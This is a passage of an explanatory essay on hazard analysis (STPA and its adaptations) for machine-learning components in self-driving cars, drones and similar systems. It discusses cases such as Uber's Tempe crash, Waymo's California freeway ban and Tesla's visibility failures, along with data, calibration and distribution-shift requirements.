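Grayrigg involved no machine-learning component. If a railway used a train-mounted camera with image recognition for the inspection, it would need to know how often the system misses a loose bolt. It would also still need a way to notice that an inspection had not happened, because an error rate measured on photographs of points doesn't cover points that nobody photographed.

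The NTSB report on Tempe cites the grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* as earlier evidence of automation complacency. The ship left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995, and soon afterwards the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, and marked the change with small letters on its display and a brief sound. The autopilot kept using the estimates as if they were satellite positions. About a day and a half later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course.

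The officers had checked their position regularly, but mostly against the same receiver, although the bridge had a separate radio navigation system. In STPA terms, the feedback kept its usual form after it was no longer a measurement. The *Royal Majesty* had no learned component either, but an engineer who adds one to a car faces a similar problem, because the rest of the car receives the same label, "bicycle", whether the classifier had a clear view or was close to guessing. In both cases, a second source of information helps only if somebody compares it with the first.

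### Waymo's freeway ban and its crash record

Waymo's robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety".

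The California DMV's ban on Waymo robotaxis on freeways applies to public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the ban did not cover. It was the company's second freeway pause of the year.

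Yet Waymo has also published its own analyses, in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable.

The two findings are compatible, partly because one concerns injury crashes, which are losses, and the other concerns driving into closed work zones, which is a hazard. That hazard becomes a loss only if someone is in the way. A car that enters an empty closure and leaves again has broken the constraint that it must stay out, but it doesn't add to the injury count.

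Even if such incidents did injure people, the average might hardly change. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and the robotaxis had 200, which is 80 percent fewer. Ten more injury crashes in construction zones would raise the robotaxis' total to 210, still 79 percent fewer. Those ten crashes would fall almost entirely on road workers, who are a tiny share of the people near the cars. Road workers would reasonably want to know how the cars behave around them, and they cannot learn that from an average over all the cars' driving.

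Shared software is another reason to take a handful of incidents seriously. If a robotaxi drives into a closure because of how its software interprets cones and barriers, other cars running that software may make the same mistake at a similar closure, whereas one person's mistake is little evidence of what the next driver will do. The repeated incidents fit this explanation but do not prove it.

The broken constraint does not make the average irrelevant either. People drive into work zones too, and if the ban puts freeway passengers into cars with worse drivers, it could cause more injuries than it prevents. Whether the ban is justified depends on how the robotaxis compare with human drivers on freeways, and on what rate of such errors a regulator should accept. The DMV did not have to settle those questions for every road at once. It barred the cars from freeways and left them running on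 city streets. It could do this because California requires a permit and can change its terms, whereas Arizona in 2018 had not even asked Uber for an application.

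## What changes when a component is specified by data?

One flaw in the software of Uber's test car was a rule that delayed emergency braking for one second. Engineers had written that rule, so investigators could find it and Uber could delete it. Another flaw was that the software kept changing the label it gave Elaine Herzberg, which no written rule told it to do. The labels presumably came from a component that had learned from examples, and such a component has no line of code for an engineer to correct.

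According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), learned components differ from conventional ones because they are specified by a set of training examples rather than a written description.

### A rule for every input, or a rate over many

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the two kinds of requirement as formulas. Let *i* be an input, such as one camera image, and *M(i)* the component's output for it. *A(i)* means that the input meets the assumptions about where and how the component will work, and *G* is what the output must satisfy. The deterministic requirement is:

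> For every *i*, if *A(i)* is true, then *G(i, M(i))* is true.

For a pedestrian detector, *A* might be that a person is within 50 metres and at least half visible, and *G* that the detector marks that person. A single miss breaks the requirement. The statistical requirement is:

> The probability that *G(i, M(i))* is true, given that *A(i)* is true, is at least *AC*.

*AC* is the acceptance criterion, for example 0.999. The probability weights each input by how often it occurs in the operational design domain, and Burton points out that nobody can fully know those weights for real roads. Engineers therefore run a sample of tests and divide the failures by the number of tests. This estimate is good only if the sample has roughly the same mix of cases as the road.

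As with learned components, engineers can rarely prove that written software follows its rule for every input, so they rely on tests. But they can still use the rule to work out the right output for an input they have not tested. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, doubted that anyone could write such a rule for "pedestrian", since it would have to cover a child in a dinosaur costume and a man carrying a mattress. Partial rules are still possible. For instance, pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, so software can discard anything taller. This removes some false alarms but does not find pedestrians the detector has missed.

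The National Academies committee illustrates the gap between the two traditions with ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. The best classifier it cites, from a 2019 paper, gets 97.0 percent right, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. The comparison is loose because the classifier's error rate is per photograph, while safety targets are usually per hour of operation, and the 2019 result is dated. But even a tenfold cut in errors, to 99.7 percent accuracy, would leave an error rate three million times the target. The committee concludes that designers must build systems that are safer than their learned components.

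### What the examples leave out

Nobody can collect every possible camera image, so a specification made of examples is always incomplete. Engineers fill the gaps by assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an output between theirs. A detector trained on images of people at 20 and 40 metres will probably detect a person at 30 metres. It is much less clear which images fall between one of a person standing up and one of a person lying in the road under a blanket.

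The National Academies committee notes that coverage is hard even to define for images, because every image differs from every other in many pixels. Designers can still specify how much data to collect and how it must vary, for example in distance, clothing and light. But they have to think of those variations first, as an STPA analyst has to think of the contexts that make a command unsafe.

The examples can also be wrong. If the person marking an image overlooks a pedestrian, the image trains the detector to treat that pedestrian as background.

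The choice of test examples also matters. Researchers usually score pedestrian detectors on the "reasonable" subset of a dataset. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) shows that this subset can exclude a person standing directly in front of the vehicle. A detector could miss that person without affecting its published miss rate.

Better data does help. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) started with a detector that had a night-time miss rate of 20 percent, averaged over several false-alarm settings. Training on a full set of real night images reduced this to 14 percent. Because labelled night images are scarce and expensive, they also converted labelled daytime images into artificial night scenes. Training on these alone reduced the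 rate to 16 percent, and adding a limited number of real night images reduced it to 14 percent.

### Errors without a fault

Burton describes how a learned component can go wrong even when the camera, the computer and the code that runs the model are all working properly. Limited data or the design of the model leaves the component with weaknesses, which Burton calls insufficiencies. An insufficiency has no effect until some input triggers it and the component gives a wrong output. If later processing does not catch the error, the system may act unsafely.

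Training doesn't remove every insufficiency. It rarely reduces the error on the training examples to zero, and even zero error there wouldn't guarantee correct results on new images. Training also can't remove errors that come from the scene itself, such as when a parked van blocks the camera's view.

Repairs are also less precise than for written code. Engineers usually add examples and retrain the component, which can change how it behaves in other situations. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different result even with the same examples, so an earlier safety assessment may not apply to the new version.

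They also argue that learned components need no new kind of failure analysis, because every fault shows up as a wrong output for some input. That is reasonable for a single output, but an error rate doesn't show how the errors are grouped. Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second and the detector misses a pedestrian in 30 images out of 3,000, an error rate of 1 percent. If the misses are scattered, the detector usually finds the pedestrian again in the next image, but if they are consecutive, the car does not detect the pedestrian for a full second. An analyst who assumed independent errors would badly underestimate the chance of the long gap, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one image probably hides them in the next. Burton therefore suggests that a specification may also need to limit the number of successive errors.

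A component can also give right answers for the wrong reason. The National Academies committee describes a system that was meant to distinguish bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Ordinary tests may not reveal such a shortcut, because the bears in the test photographs are probably standing in snow too. Testers have to include photographs that lack the usual background, such as one of a bear on a lawn.

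The equivalent on a road might be a detector that relies on crosswalk stripes to recognize pedestrians. Uber's path prediction did not account for jaywalkers, but an engineer could have found that omission by reading the code. A detector trained mostly on people at crosswalks could also fail to account for jaywalkers, without anyone having decided that it should.

### Rare cases and distribution shift

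Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. Training usually reduces the average error over all the examples, so a rare case has little influence on the result. Two invented pedestrian detectors show what this can do:

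| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrians missed by day | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Pedestrians missed at night | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average if 5% of cases are at night | 0.195% | 0.215% |
| Average if 50% of cases are at night | 1.05% | 0.35% |

If 5 percent of cases are at night, detector A's average error is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195 percent. Detector B's is slightly higher, so a developer who compares averages will choose A, although it misses four times as many people in the dark as B does. Out of 100,000 pedestrians, A misses 95 of the 95,000 who are out by day and 100 of the 5,000 who are out at night.

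Now suppose that in winter half the cases are at night. Detector A's average error rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05 percent, more than five times as high as in summer, although the detector has not changed. It would therefore meet a requirement of at most 0.2 percent error in summer but not in winter.

This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or test a component and those that occur in use. Here the shift occurs because rare cases become common. According to the National Academies committee, it can also occur because the training data leave out part of the operational design domain or come from a simulation that differs from the real world.

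The committee recommends setting accuracy targets for each scenario, with lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm. For detector A, separate error rates of 0.1 percent by day and 2 percent at night would remain valid if the share of night cases changed. But "night" includes both bright shopping streets and unlit lanes, so the 2 percent could change if the car spent more time in the lanes.

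Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A standard score for finding and locating objects fell by up to 62.9 percent at night. Performance on buses was the most sensitive to conditions, and the training images contained only 2,732 buses, compared with 139,549 cars. This fits the idea that performance falls most on rare cases, but the foggy test images contained just 23 buses, so the result for buses in fog is uncertain.

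Mahin and colleagues designed the study to isolate the effect of weather and light, but the clear and adverse images came from different datasets, which may also differ in their cameras and streets. A manufacturer would also be foolish to train a detector only on clear days, so 62.9 percent is a poor estimate of how much performance a commercial car's detector would lose at night.

### Noticing that the car has left its domain

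If a detector performs badly at night, its makers could exclude night driving from the operational design domain. The car must then detect when it is outside that domain. A clock and a map can help, but recognising fog or poor light may require another learned component, which will also make errors.

To build such a component, engineers collect examples from inside and outside the domain and train a classifier to tell them apart. They then choose a threshold that catches nearly every departure without raising too many false alarms. Their estimate of the classifier's error rate is valid only if the test examples represent the ways cars will leave the domain in service. The committee warns that nobody can check this before the system enters service.

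Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), shows how such a check can fail. The system relies on cameras alone, and is supposed to detect when their view has deteriorated and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has linked nine incidents, one of them fatal, to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The conditions of concern include glare and airborne material. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

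NHTSA has not said whether the function is a learned component, and its investigation was still open in July 2026, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The nine incidents don't give an error rate, because nobody has reported how often the warning came in time. But a check that uses the same cameras as the driving system has an obvious weakness, because the same conditions can impair both. Extra weight-on-wheels switches on the Tupolev in Moscow would have had the same weakness.

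### Why a cautious controller needs calibration

A controller can allow for a detector's errors if it has some indication of when they are likely. Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each output, and calibration is how closely those scores match how often the detector is right. If a well-calibrated detector gives 1,000 detections a confidence of 0.8, about 800 of them are correct. Engineers measure calibration by sorting detections into bands by confidence and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share that are correct.

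Suppose a car slows down whenever its detector estimates a more than 1 percent chance that an object ahead is a person. The detector gives a dark shape by the kerb a 0.2 percent chance, so the car maintains its speed. If 0.2 percent of such shapes are people, this is what the designers wanted. But if 3 percent are, the car passes 30 people without slowing down for every thousand such shapes, even though the controller follows its rule every time.

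The National Academies committee wants systems to respond to doubt by acting cautiously and gathering more sensor data. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, and at night it could turn up its headlights. Treating every doubtful shape as a person would bring back the false alarms that Uber's one-second delay was meant to suppress.

A detector can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. If 5 percent of shapes are people, a detector that gives every shape a 5 percent chance of being a person is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't distinguish people from other shapes. Good calibration on average can also hide a serious error in particular conditions. Suppose the controller assumes that detector A always has a 0.2 percent chance of missing a pedestrian. If 5 percent of cases are at night, that is almost exactly right on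 average. But in the dark, when caution matters most, the true chance is 2 percent, ten times higher.

Engineers need comparatively little data to calibrate a component, but the data must match the conditions of use as closely as possible. Distribution shift can therefore make the confidence scores unreliable as well as the detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street images in which recalibration improved the scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The improved scores would give a controller a better estimate of how unreliable the detections were, which would help it decide when to slow down. However, a detector gives scores only for the objects it reports, so if it misses a pedestrian altogether, the controller receives no score that could prompt it to slow down.

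### Which parts of STPA still work

Much of STPA carries over to learned components because it does not depend on anything being broken. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for controllers that learn by trial and error, but leaves the first step unchanged: the analyst defines losses, hazards and safety constraints for the whole system.

The analyst can still list unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, teams, computer programs and AI agents as possible controllers, and applies the same procedure to their commands. For example, "The software does not brake when a person is about to enter the car's path" is a valid entry whether engineers wrote the software or trained it.

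Explaining how the unsafe action could happen is harder. An analyst would normally look for a flaw in the controller's decision rule, such as Uber's one-second wait. In a learned controller, the decision logic is spread across a neural network, and Senczyszyn and colleagues note that this makes it hard to isolate the reasoning behind a particular command. If a car has a learned detector but a written braking rule, the analyst can still read the rule, which is a good reason to keep the two separate. Salay and colleagues likewise recommended that the car industry's standard not encourage a single network that does everything from reading the sensors to steering.

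The process model also becomes harder to inspect. Uber's system recorded how it classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go, so investigators could compare those records with what she did. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may have no identifiable variable for "pedestrian".

Even with a separate detector, a detector error is always a possible explanation for a wrong process model, but that explanation is little help to a designer. A useful loss scenario has to identify the circumstances in which the detector errs, and analysts cannot read these directly from the network's parameters. In extensions of STPA, analysts try to find them by testing the component and examining its training data.

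A learned component also cannot fully meet some of the requirements that STPA produces. Inverting the unsafe control action leads to a requirement that the detector find every person in the car's path, which no learned detector will do on every road. Designers can keep the absolute constraint for the car as a whole and set a measurable error rate for the detector, but they then have to show how the rest of the system will prevent a collision when the detector misses a pedestrian.

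## How can the analysis reach the training data and the learned model?

Researchers have tried several ways to connect a learned component's errors to something an engineer can change. Some extend the control structure to include the people who collect the data and train the model. Others analyse the layers of the network, run experiments on the finished controller, or list the mistakes developers can make at each stage of training. The extra work these methods require is worthwhile only if it leads to requirements that plain STPA would miss, so it helps to know what plain STPA can find without looking inside the component.

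### Leaving the component closed

In *Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off*, Banik, Kim and colleagues (2024), including Leveson and Thomas, analysed a small uncrewed aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Its vision system locates the landing pad by using a camera to detect an AprilTag, a pattern printed on the pad.

The team began with a control structure for the whole aircraft and its remote pilot, then expanded one box at a time until they reached the vision system. They stopped at the box that detects the marker and did not specify its algorithm, so their findings would apply to a learned detector as well as to a hand-coded one.

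One unsafe control action is that the vision system stops supplying the pad's position during the landing. The analysts found that this could happen if the system wrongly registers the aircraft as below the height at which it stops using the marker, if something covers the marker, or if the light is too poor. In another scenario, a neighbouring marker of a different size causes the system to report the wrong position.

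The aircraft therefore needs a second altitude measurement, perhaps from an infrared beacon on the pad. Each pad needs its own identity and several markers of different sizes, so that the camera can still find one marker if something hides another. The pilot has to check that nothing covers the markers, and the aircraft should fly only in suitable light.

Writing these requirements took no knowledge of how the detector works. But the lighting limit is still "TBD", and Banik and colleagues note that somebody will have to find it by experiment. They had not yet tested any of the remedies. An analyst who treats the detector as a black box can work out that light matters, but not how much light this detector needs, or whether a detector trained on dry landing pads will recognise a wet one.

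### Adding the developers

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched for earlier attempts to apply STPA to systems that learn. They narrowed 144 papers down to 31, of which 29 modelled only the system in operation and two also modelled its development.

The imbalance looks worse than it is because the sample is rather loose. It includes a software tool for STPA and a privacy study of smart televisions, neither of which is likely to model neural network training. Still, most of the papers concern autonomous vehicles, ships and robots, and an analyst who models only how these systems operate will have trouble tracing an error back to the training data.

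Qi and colleagues therefore propose DeepSTPA, which keeps STPA's steps but adds control loops for preparing data, training the model and evaluating it. Their example is an automatic emergency brake controlled by reinforcement learning. During training, a program drives a simulated car, receives points for what happens according to a rule called the reward function, and gradually adjusts its network to score higher.

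In the DeepSTPA diagram, the developer is a controller who writes the reward function and simulated scenarios for the training stage and chooses the network's design and settings there. Two of the unsafe control actions are providing an incomplete reward function and choosing a wrong training setting. After evaluation, the trained network goes into the car. If the brake fails to act in service, the analyst can follow the arrows back to the stage where the problem began.

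The reward function is worth analysing because it works much like a written rule. Suppose it deducts 100 points for a collision and 1 point for braking when there was no danger, and braking always prevents the collision. A controller that maximises its score will brake whenever it estimates the chance of a collision at more than about 1 percent. If a developer raises the penalty for needless braking to 25 points to make the ride smoother, the controller will wait until its estimate exceeds 20 percent. The car will then not brake at an estimated 15 percent chance of hitting someone, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to ignore that risk.

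An analyst who sees this can require the developer to keep the penalty for needless braking at or below one hundredth of the penalty for a collision. This precise requirement is much more useful than "the brake must act in time", and an analyst who looked only at the car would be unlikely to write it.

Qi and colleagues say that the original STPA cannot identify such actions unless somebody models the development stages. This is true but slightly unfair to STPA, because the handbook already allows any person or organisation to be a controller. An analyst could treat the choice of penalties as a developer's command, like an engineering manager's approval of an aircraft without a wind sensor. DeepSTPA's ready-made diagram of loops is probably a useful reminder to do so, since 29 of the 31 papers left development out.

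Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, reached a similar position from outside transport. They applied STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and an image generator, and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE. They hardly had to change the step that identifies unsafe control actions. But they drew the system boundary around data collection, development and use instead of around the model, because developers can choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them.

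Missing feedback between teams was a problem across their cases. The people who train a model often use data that another group collected earlier for its own purposes, with no channel between the two. If the developers of a pedestrian detector find that it misses people in wheelchairs, they need a way to ask the image collectors for more pictures of them, and the collectors need to know which images the detector gets wrong. An STPA analyst would quickly spot both gaps once the two teams were on the diagram.

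The lead author carried out all three analyses, and Rismani and colleagues did not have a second team apply unmodified STPA to the same systems. Their work therefore shows that STPA can cover the development of a learned component, but it does not show that a careful analyst would find more with PHASE than with the STPA handbook.

### Opening the network

DeepSTPA's other extension analyses the inside of the network and is much less convincing. The braking controller uses a deep Q-network, which estimates how many points each possible action will eventually earn in the current situation. The controller takes the action with the highest estimate.

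Qi and colleagues divide this network into layers and look for unsafe control actions in each. One is using too large a window or step in a layer that slides a small window across its input to pick out features, which loses detail. Another is estimating the value of an action wrongly. For example, if braking is worth 7 points and driving on is worth 3, but the network estimates 7 for braking and 8 for driving on, the car drives on.

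Neither of these is an unsafe control action in the handbook's sense, because neither names a command or its context. They are possible causes and belong among the loss scenarios. Adding the context would make them useful in practice. "The window is too large", for example, doesn't specify what the window is too large for. If the car has to recognise a pedestrian at 50 metres in order to stop, and its camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, a person half a metre wide spans only about 17 pixels. A developer could check whether the layers preserve detail of that size. But the 50 metres comes from an analysis of the car's speed and brakes, which plain STPA already covers.

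The remedies that Qi and colleagues derive for the faulty estimates are also generic, and none includes a test that the controller could fail. They recommend more varied training data, a balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, replaying past experience during training, and extra rewards for intermediate progress, all of which are standard techniques in reinforcement learning. Their description of the training stage already includes the store of past experience that replay needs.

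Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes, and plain STPA as "partial". These ratings are their own and are not based on a count of real hazards. The plain STPA analysis also comes from Sun, Li and Zio's comparison of four methods, which covered a basic emergency brake with sensors, a controller and actuators. A diagram with more boxes will produce more entries, but a plain STPA analysis of the same learned brake as DeepSTPA would be needed to show that the extra entries matter. Qi and colleagues also rate DeepSTPA as slower, more expensive and more complex.

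### Experimenting on the finished controller

In Senczyszyn and colleagues' RL-STPA, the analyst splits a mission into phases and runs experiments to find where the controller behaves dangerously in each phase. The analyst does not try to interpret the neural network itself.

The analysts tried the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. A single network controls the whole flight, with no separate part for avoiding trees. The analysts divided the flight into three parts (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing) and then treated "avoid the obstacle" as if it were a command. The drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when nothing is there, or avoid the tree too late or too weakly.

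The published results cover obstacle avoidance. In each run, the drone starts at a fixed distance from the obstacle and has to reach a point on the other side.

| Obstacle | Wind | Successful runs out of 20 | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tree | None | 20 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 20 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 19 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 11 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 8 | 40% |
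| Three trees close together | None | 18 | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude from this that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles are like those in its training. Twenty runs are far too few to support that conclusion. Even 20 successes in 20 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and at 4.5 m/s the drone failed once. If its true failure rate at that wind speed is 5 percent per tree, and failures at different trees are independent, it would get past ten trees on only about 60 percent of flights.

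A worse problem is that the drone broke its safety constraint in the easiest conditions tested, the calm runs with one tree. In the first step, the analysts had defined coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard, and the drone came that close. It hit nothing, and these runs all count as successes despite the violation.

The division into phases also has a weakness, because each test begins from a controlled starting position. On a real flight, the drone might reach the tree fast, tilted or halfway through another turn. A controller could therefore pass the test for every phase and still fail in the transition between two phases.

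Even so, RL-STPA helps set the maximum wind speed for the drone, which an analyst using plain STPA would have left as "TBD". These experiments show that performance drops sharply somewhere between 4.5 and 9 m/s, so the limit has to be below that. In response, the developers added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they have not reported how well the retrained drone flies.

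The experiments showed that the drone's avoidance manoeuvres were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong in the 9 m/s wind, but nobody knows what in the network causes this. The analysts also test only the disturbances they think of. Their list is a reasonable start because it includes sensor noise, delays, blocked views and fog, but Senczyszyn and colleagues accept that it may miss rare cases.

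### Lists of what can go wrong

An analyst who is not a machine-learning specialist may not know which mistakes to look for in training. Three other methods offer prompts.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, sort dangerous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether the developers' tests had led them to expect such behaviour. This gives four modes, with examples from cars and an uncrewed aircraft:

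| | Accurate | With an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Expected** | A car correctly measures its distance to an old lane marking that roadworks have replaced | A car places the edge of its lane further away than it is, because developers did not allow for sensor errors |
| **Unexpected** | An aircraft banks left to avoid another one head-on, which earned a high reward in training, but the rules of the air require both to turn right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

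The "accurate" column is the most valuable part of the scheme. In both problems the component got the answer right by the measure used in training, so an error rate would not reveal them. A better detector would find the old lane marking even more reliably, so the developers have to add roadworks to the training examples and mark which lines are in force, or change what the training rewards.

An STPA analyst could well have thought of a car following old lane markings. Smith and colleagues then direct the analyst to the training data and the objective the network optimises, where the remedy probably lies. But the distinction between "expected" and "unexpected" depends on what the developers happened to test, so two teams could classify the same missed pedestrian differently. Smith and colleagues illustrate the modes without applying them to a complete system. They also leave out interactions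 between components, and analysing those is STPA's main strength.

*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022) adapts HAZOP's guide words to systems that sense their surroundings. It covers environmental effects and machine-learning failures, and includes a partial analysis of a road vehicle. The method suits the perception side of a control loop, where the danger usually begins with wrong information rather than a wrong command.

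The most detailed list is in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland. The paper adapts the form of failure mode and effects analysis that manufacturers use for processes, in which the analyst lists the steps of making a machine rather than its parts. It divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying how the finished model performs in use, and gives possible failures and remedies for each. The team doing the analysis then scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

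A safety analyst could easily miss some entries. If data collection takes too long, the season may change and the model will train on outdated conditions. If the test images derive from the training images, the results will look better than they should, so the team needs an independent test set. A model that keeps learning in service can change after its tests, so the developers should switch off learning in service.

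The remedies in other entries are weak. For incorrectly scaled data, the suggested remedy is to automate the creation of new features, which doesn't correct the scaling. For badly chosen features, the remedy is to keep records of every change, which helps an engineer find the mistake later but doesn't prevent it.

The list also doesn't include hazards. "Insufficient data" could mean too few pictures of tunnels or too few of children, and only an analysis of the vehicle can show which shortage could kill someone. Schmitt and colleagues present the method as one part of a wider safety case and plan to publish a worked example.

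### From a loss scenario to a set of images

Connecting the vehicle's hazards to the training data is the hard part. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and found little work that derives a learned component's safety requirements systematically and keeps them traceable to the whole system. They also found that the two York frameworks for doing this, one for autonomous systems and one for their learned components, don't explain in detail how to write such requirements.

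One of the schemes they describe divides requirements on data into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Combined with a loss scenario, those four words become fairly specific. Take the scenario from Tempe, in which a car does not brake for a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night:

| Quality of the data | A requirement that follows from the scenario |
| --- | --- |
| Relevance | The images come from the kind of camera the car uses, mounted at the same height |
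| Completeness | They include people pushing bicycles, prams and shopping trolleys at night, away from crosswalks |
| Accuracy | Everyone who labels the images marks a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, not a cyclist |
| Balance | There are enough of these images to affect training, even though such crossings are rare |

The accuracy requirement is the least obvious of the four. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave the same label only 81 percent of the time. Labellers could easily disagree about a person walking beside a bicycle, and a detector trained on inconsistent labels may switch between them too. There is no evidence that this caused the changing labels in Uber's car, but it is plausible, and an engineer can check for it and correct it with one page of labelling instructions. An analyst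 who studied only the car on the road would have no reason to ask about it.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins also warn that a list of links between requirements is not enough. Somebody has to explain why meeting the lower requirement satisfies the higher one. For the bicycle scenario, this would mean showing that the new images reduce the number of missed pedestrians by enough for the rest of the car to handle those still missed. After retraining, meeting the lower requirement may no longer satisfy the higher one, even if every requirement stays the same.

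The test images need similar care. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) start from types of defect instead of an STPA. For each type, they choose a measure of data quality, add images until the measure reaches its target, and check whether the component performs worse on the new images, which would reveal a weakness.

One of these measures checks combinations of conditions. Suppose a stop sign can be clean or dirty, the weather can be clear, rainy or snowy, and the light can be day, dusk or night. That makes 18 combinations, but nine well-chosen images can include every *pair* of conditions, such as a dirty sign and snow, or rain and night. With dozens of conditions, the reduction is far greater. However, the images can miss a failure that requires three particular conditions at once. The measure can also suggest absurd images, such as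 Sahu and Carlan's example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so an engineer has to filter out cases that hardly ever occur.

The process was tried on a stop-sign recogniser and a program that finds railway tracks in images. Both performed worse on the enlarged test set, so the added images revealed weaknesses.

Engineers can't also use a test set built this way to estimate the component's error rate, because they have deliberately filled it with difficult images. A detector might miss 5 percent of the signs in it and only 0.1 percent in ordinary driving. Developers need a separate, representative set to estimate the rate, and the difficult set to find where the errors are. STPA can help them choose what goes into the difficult set. Sahu and Carlan's process can find a combination that causes the detector to make errors, but a loss scenario shows whether the car would then hit anyone.

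### What plain STPA would miss

The adaptations differ in where they send the analyst to look, and the requirements they yield differ accordingly.

| Where the analyst looks | Example of a requirement | Would plain STPA reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around the closed component (Banik and colleagues) | Add a second altitude measurement | Yes, this is plain STPA |
| At the developers (Qi and colleagues, Rismani and colleagues) | Limit the penalty for needless braking | Yes, if the analyst adds the developers to the diagram |
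| At the network's layers (Qi and colleagues) | Preserve details 17 pixels wide | Probably not, but the published remedies are less specific than this |
| At the controller's behaviour in tests (Senczyszyn and colleagues) | Do not fly above a measured wind speed | It would ask for a limit but could not supply the number |
| At known mistakes in training (Smith and colleagues, Schmitt and colleagues) | Include roads with old lane markings; test on independent data | Only if the analyst knows enough about machine learning |

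Looking at the training process therefore seems worthwhile. It mainly adds knowledge about data and training, which STPA's ordinary steps can use. The case for analysing individual layers is weak so far, because such analysis has produced mostly standard advice.

None of these studies tests the question properly. A proper test would give two teams, one using plain STPA and the other an adaptation, a learned component with a flaw that neither team knows about. For example, researchers could remove every image of a person pushing something at night from the training data, then see which team asks for those images. Such a test is feasible, since the blind comparison of HAZOP and STPA worked in roughly this way.

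An analysis can also spend too much effort on the model. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) criticise most studies that apply hazard analysis to machine learning for concentrating on the model and its development and neglecting the ordinary software and people around it. Qi and colleagues found nearly the opposite, probably because they surveyed mostly vehicles and robots, while Hong and colleagues are mainly concerned with everyday software.

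Their example, an app that recommends hiking trails, shows how quickly a broad analysis can grow. With a language model's help, they listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Several of the 50, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features rather than dangerous states and would not count as hazards under the STPA handbook. But the complaint is reasonable, and the Tempe crash supports it. Engineers could correct the discarded positions and the one-second wait in Uber's software without retraining anything. Better training images might have produced a more consistent label, but the car needed to brake for Herzberg however the software labelled her.

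## How can a rule that must never be broken become a measurable requirement?

Engineers can keep "the car must not hit a pedestrian" as a rule for the whole car, but they then have to work out how often its detector can miss a pedestrian before collisions become more frequent than a regulator will accept. This maximum miss rate applies only within a stated operational design domain, and it needs a stated level of confidence because nobody can measure an error rate exactly.

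### From the car to the detector

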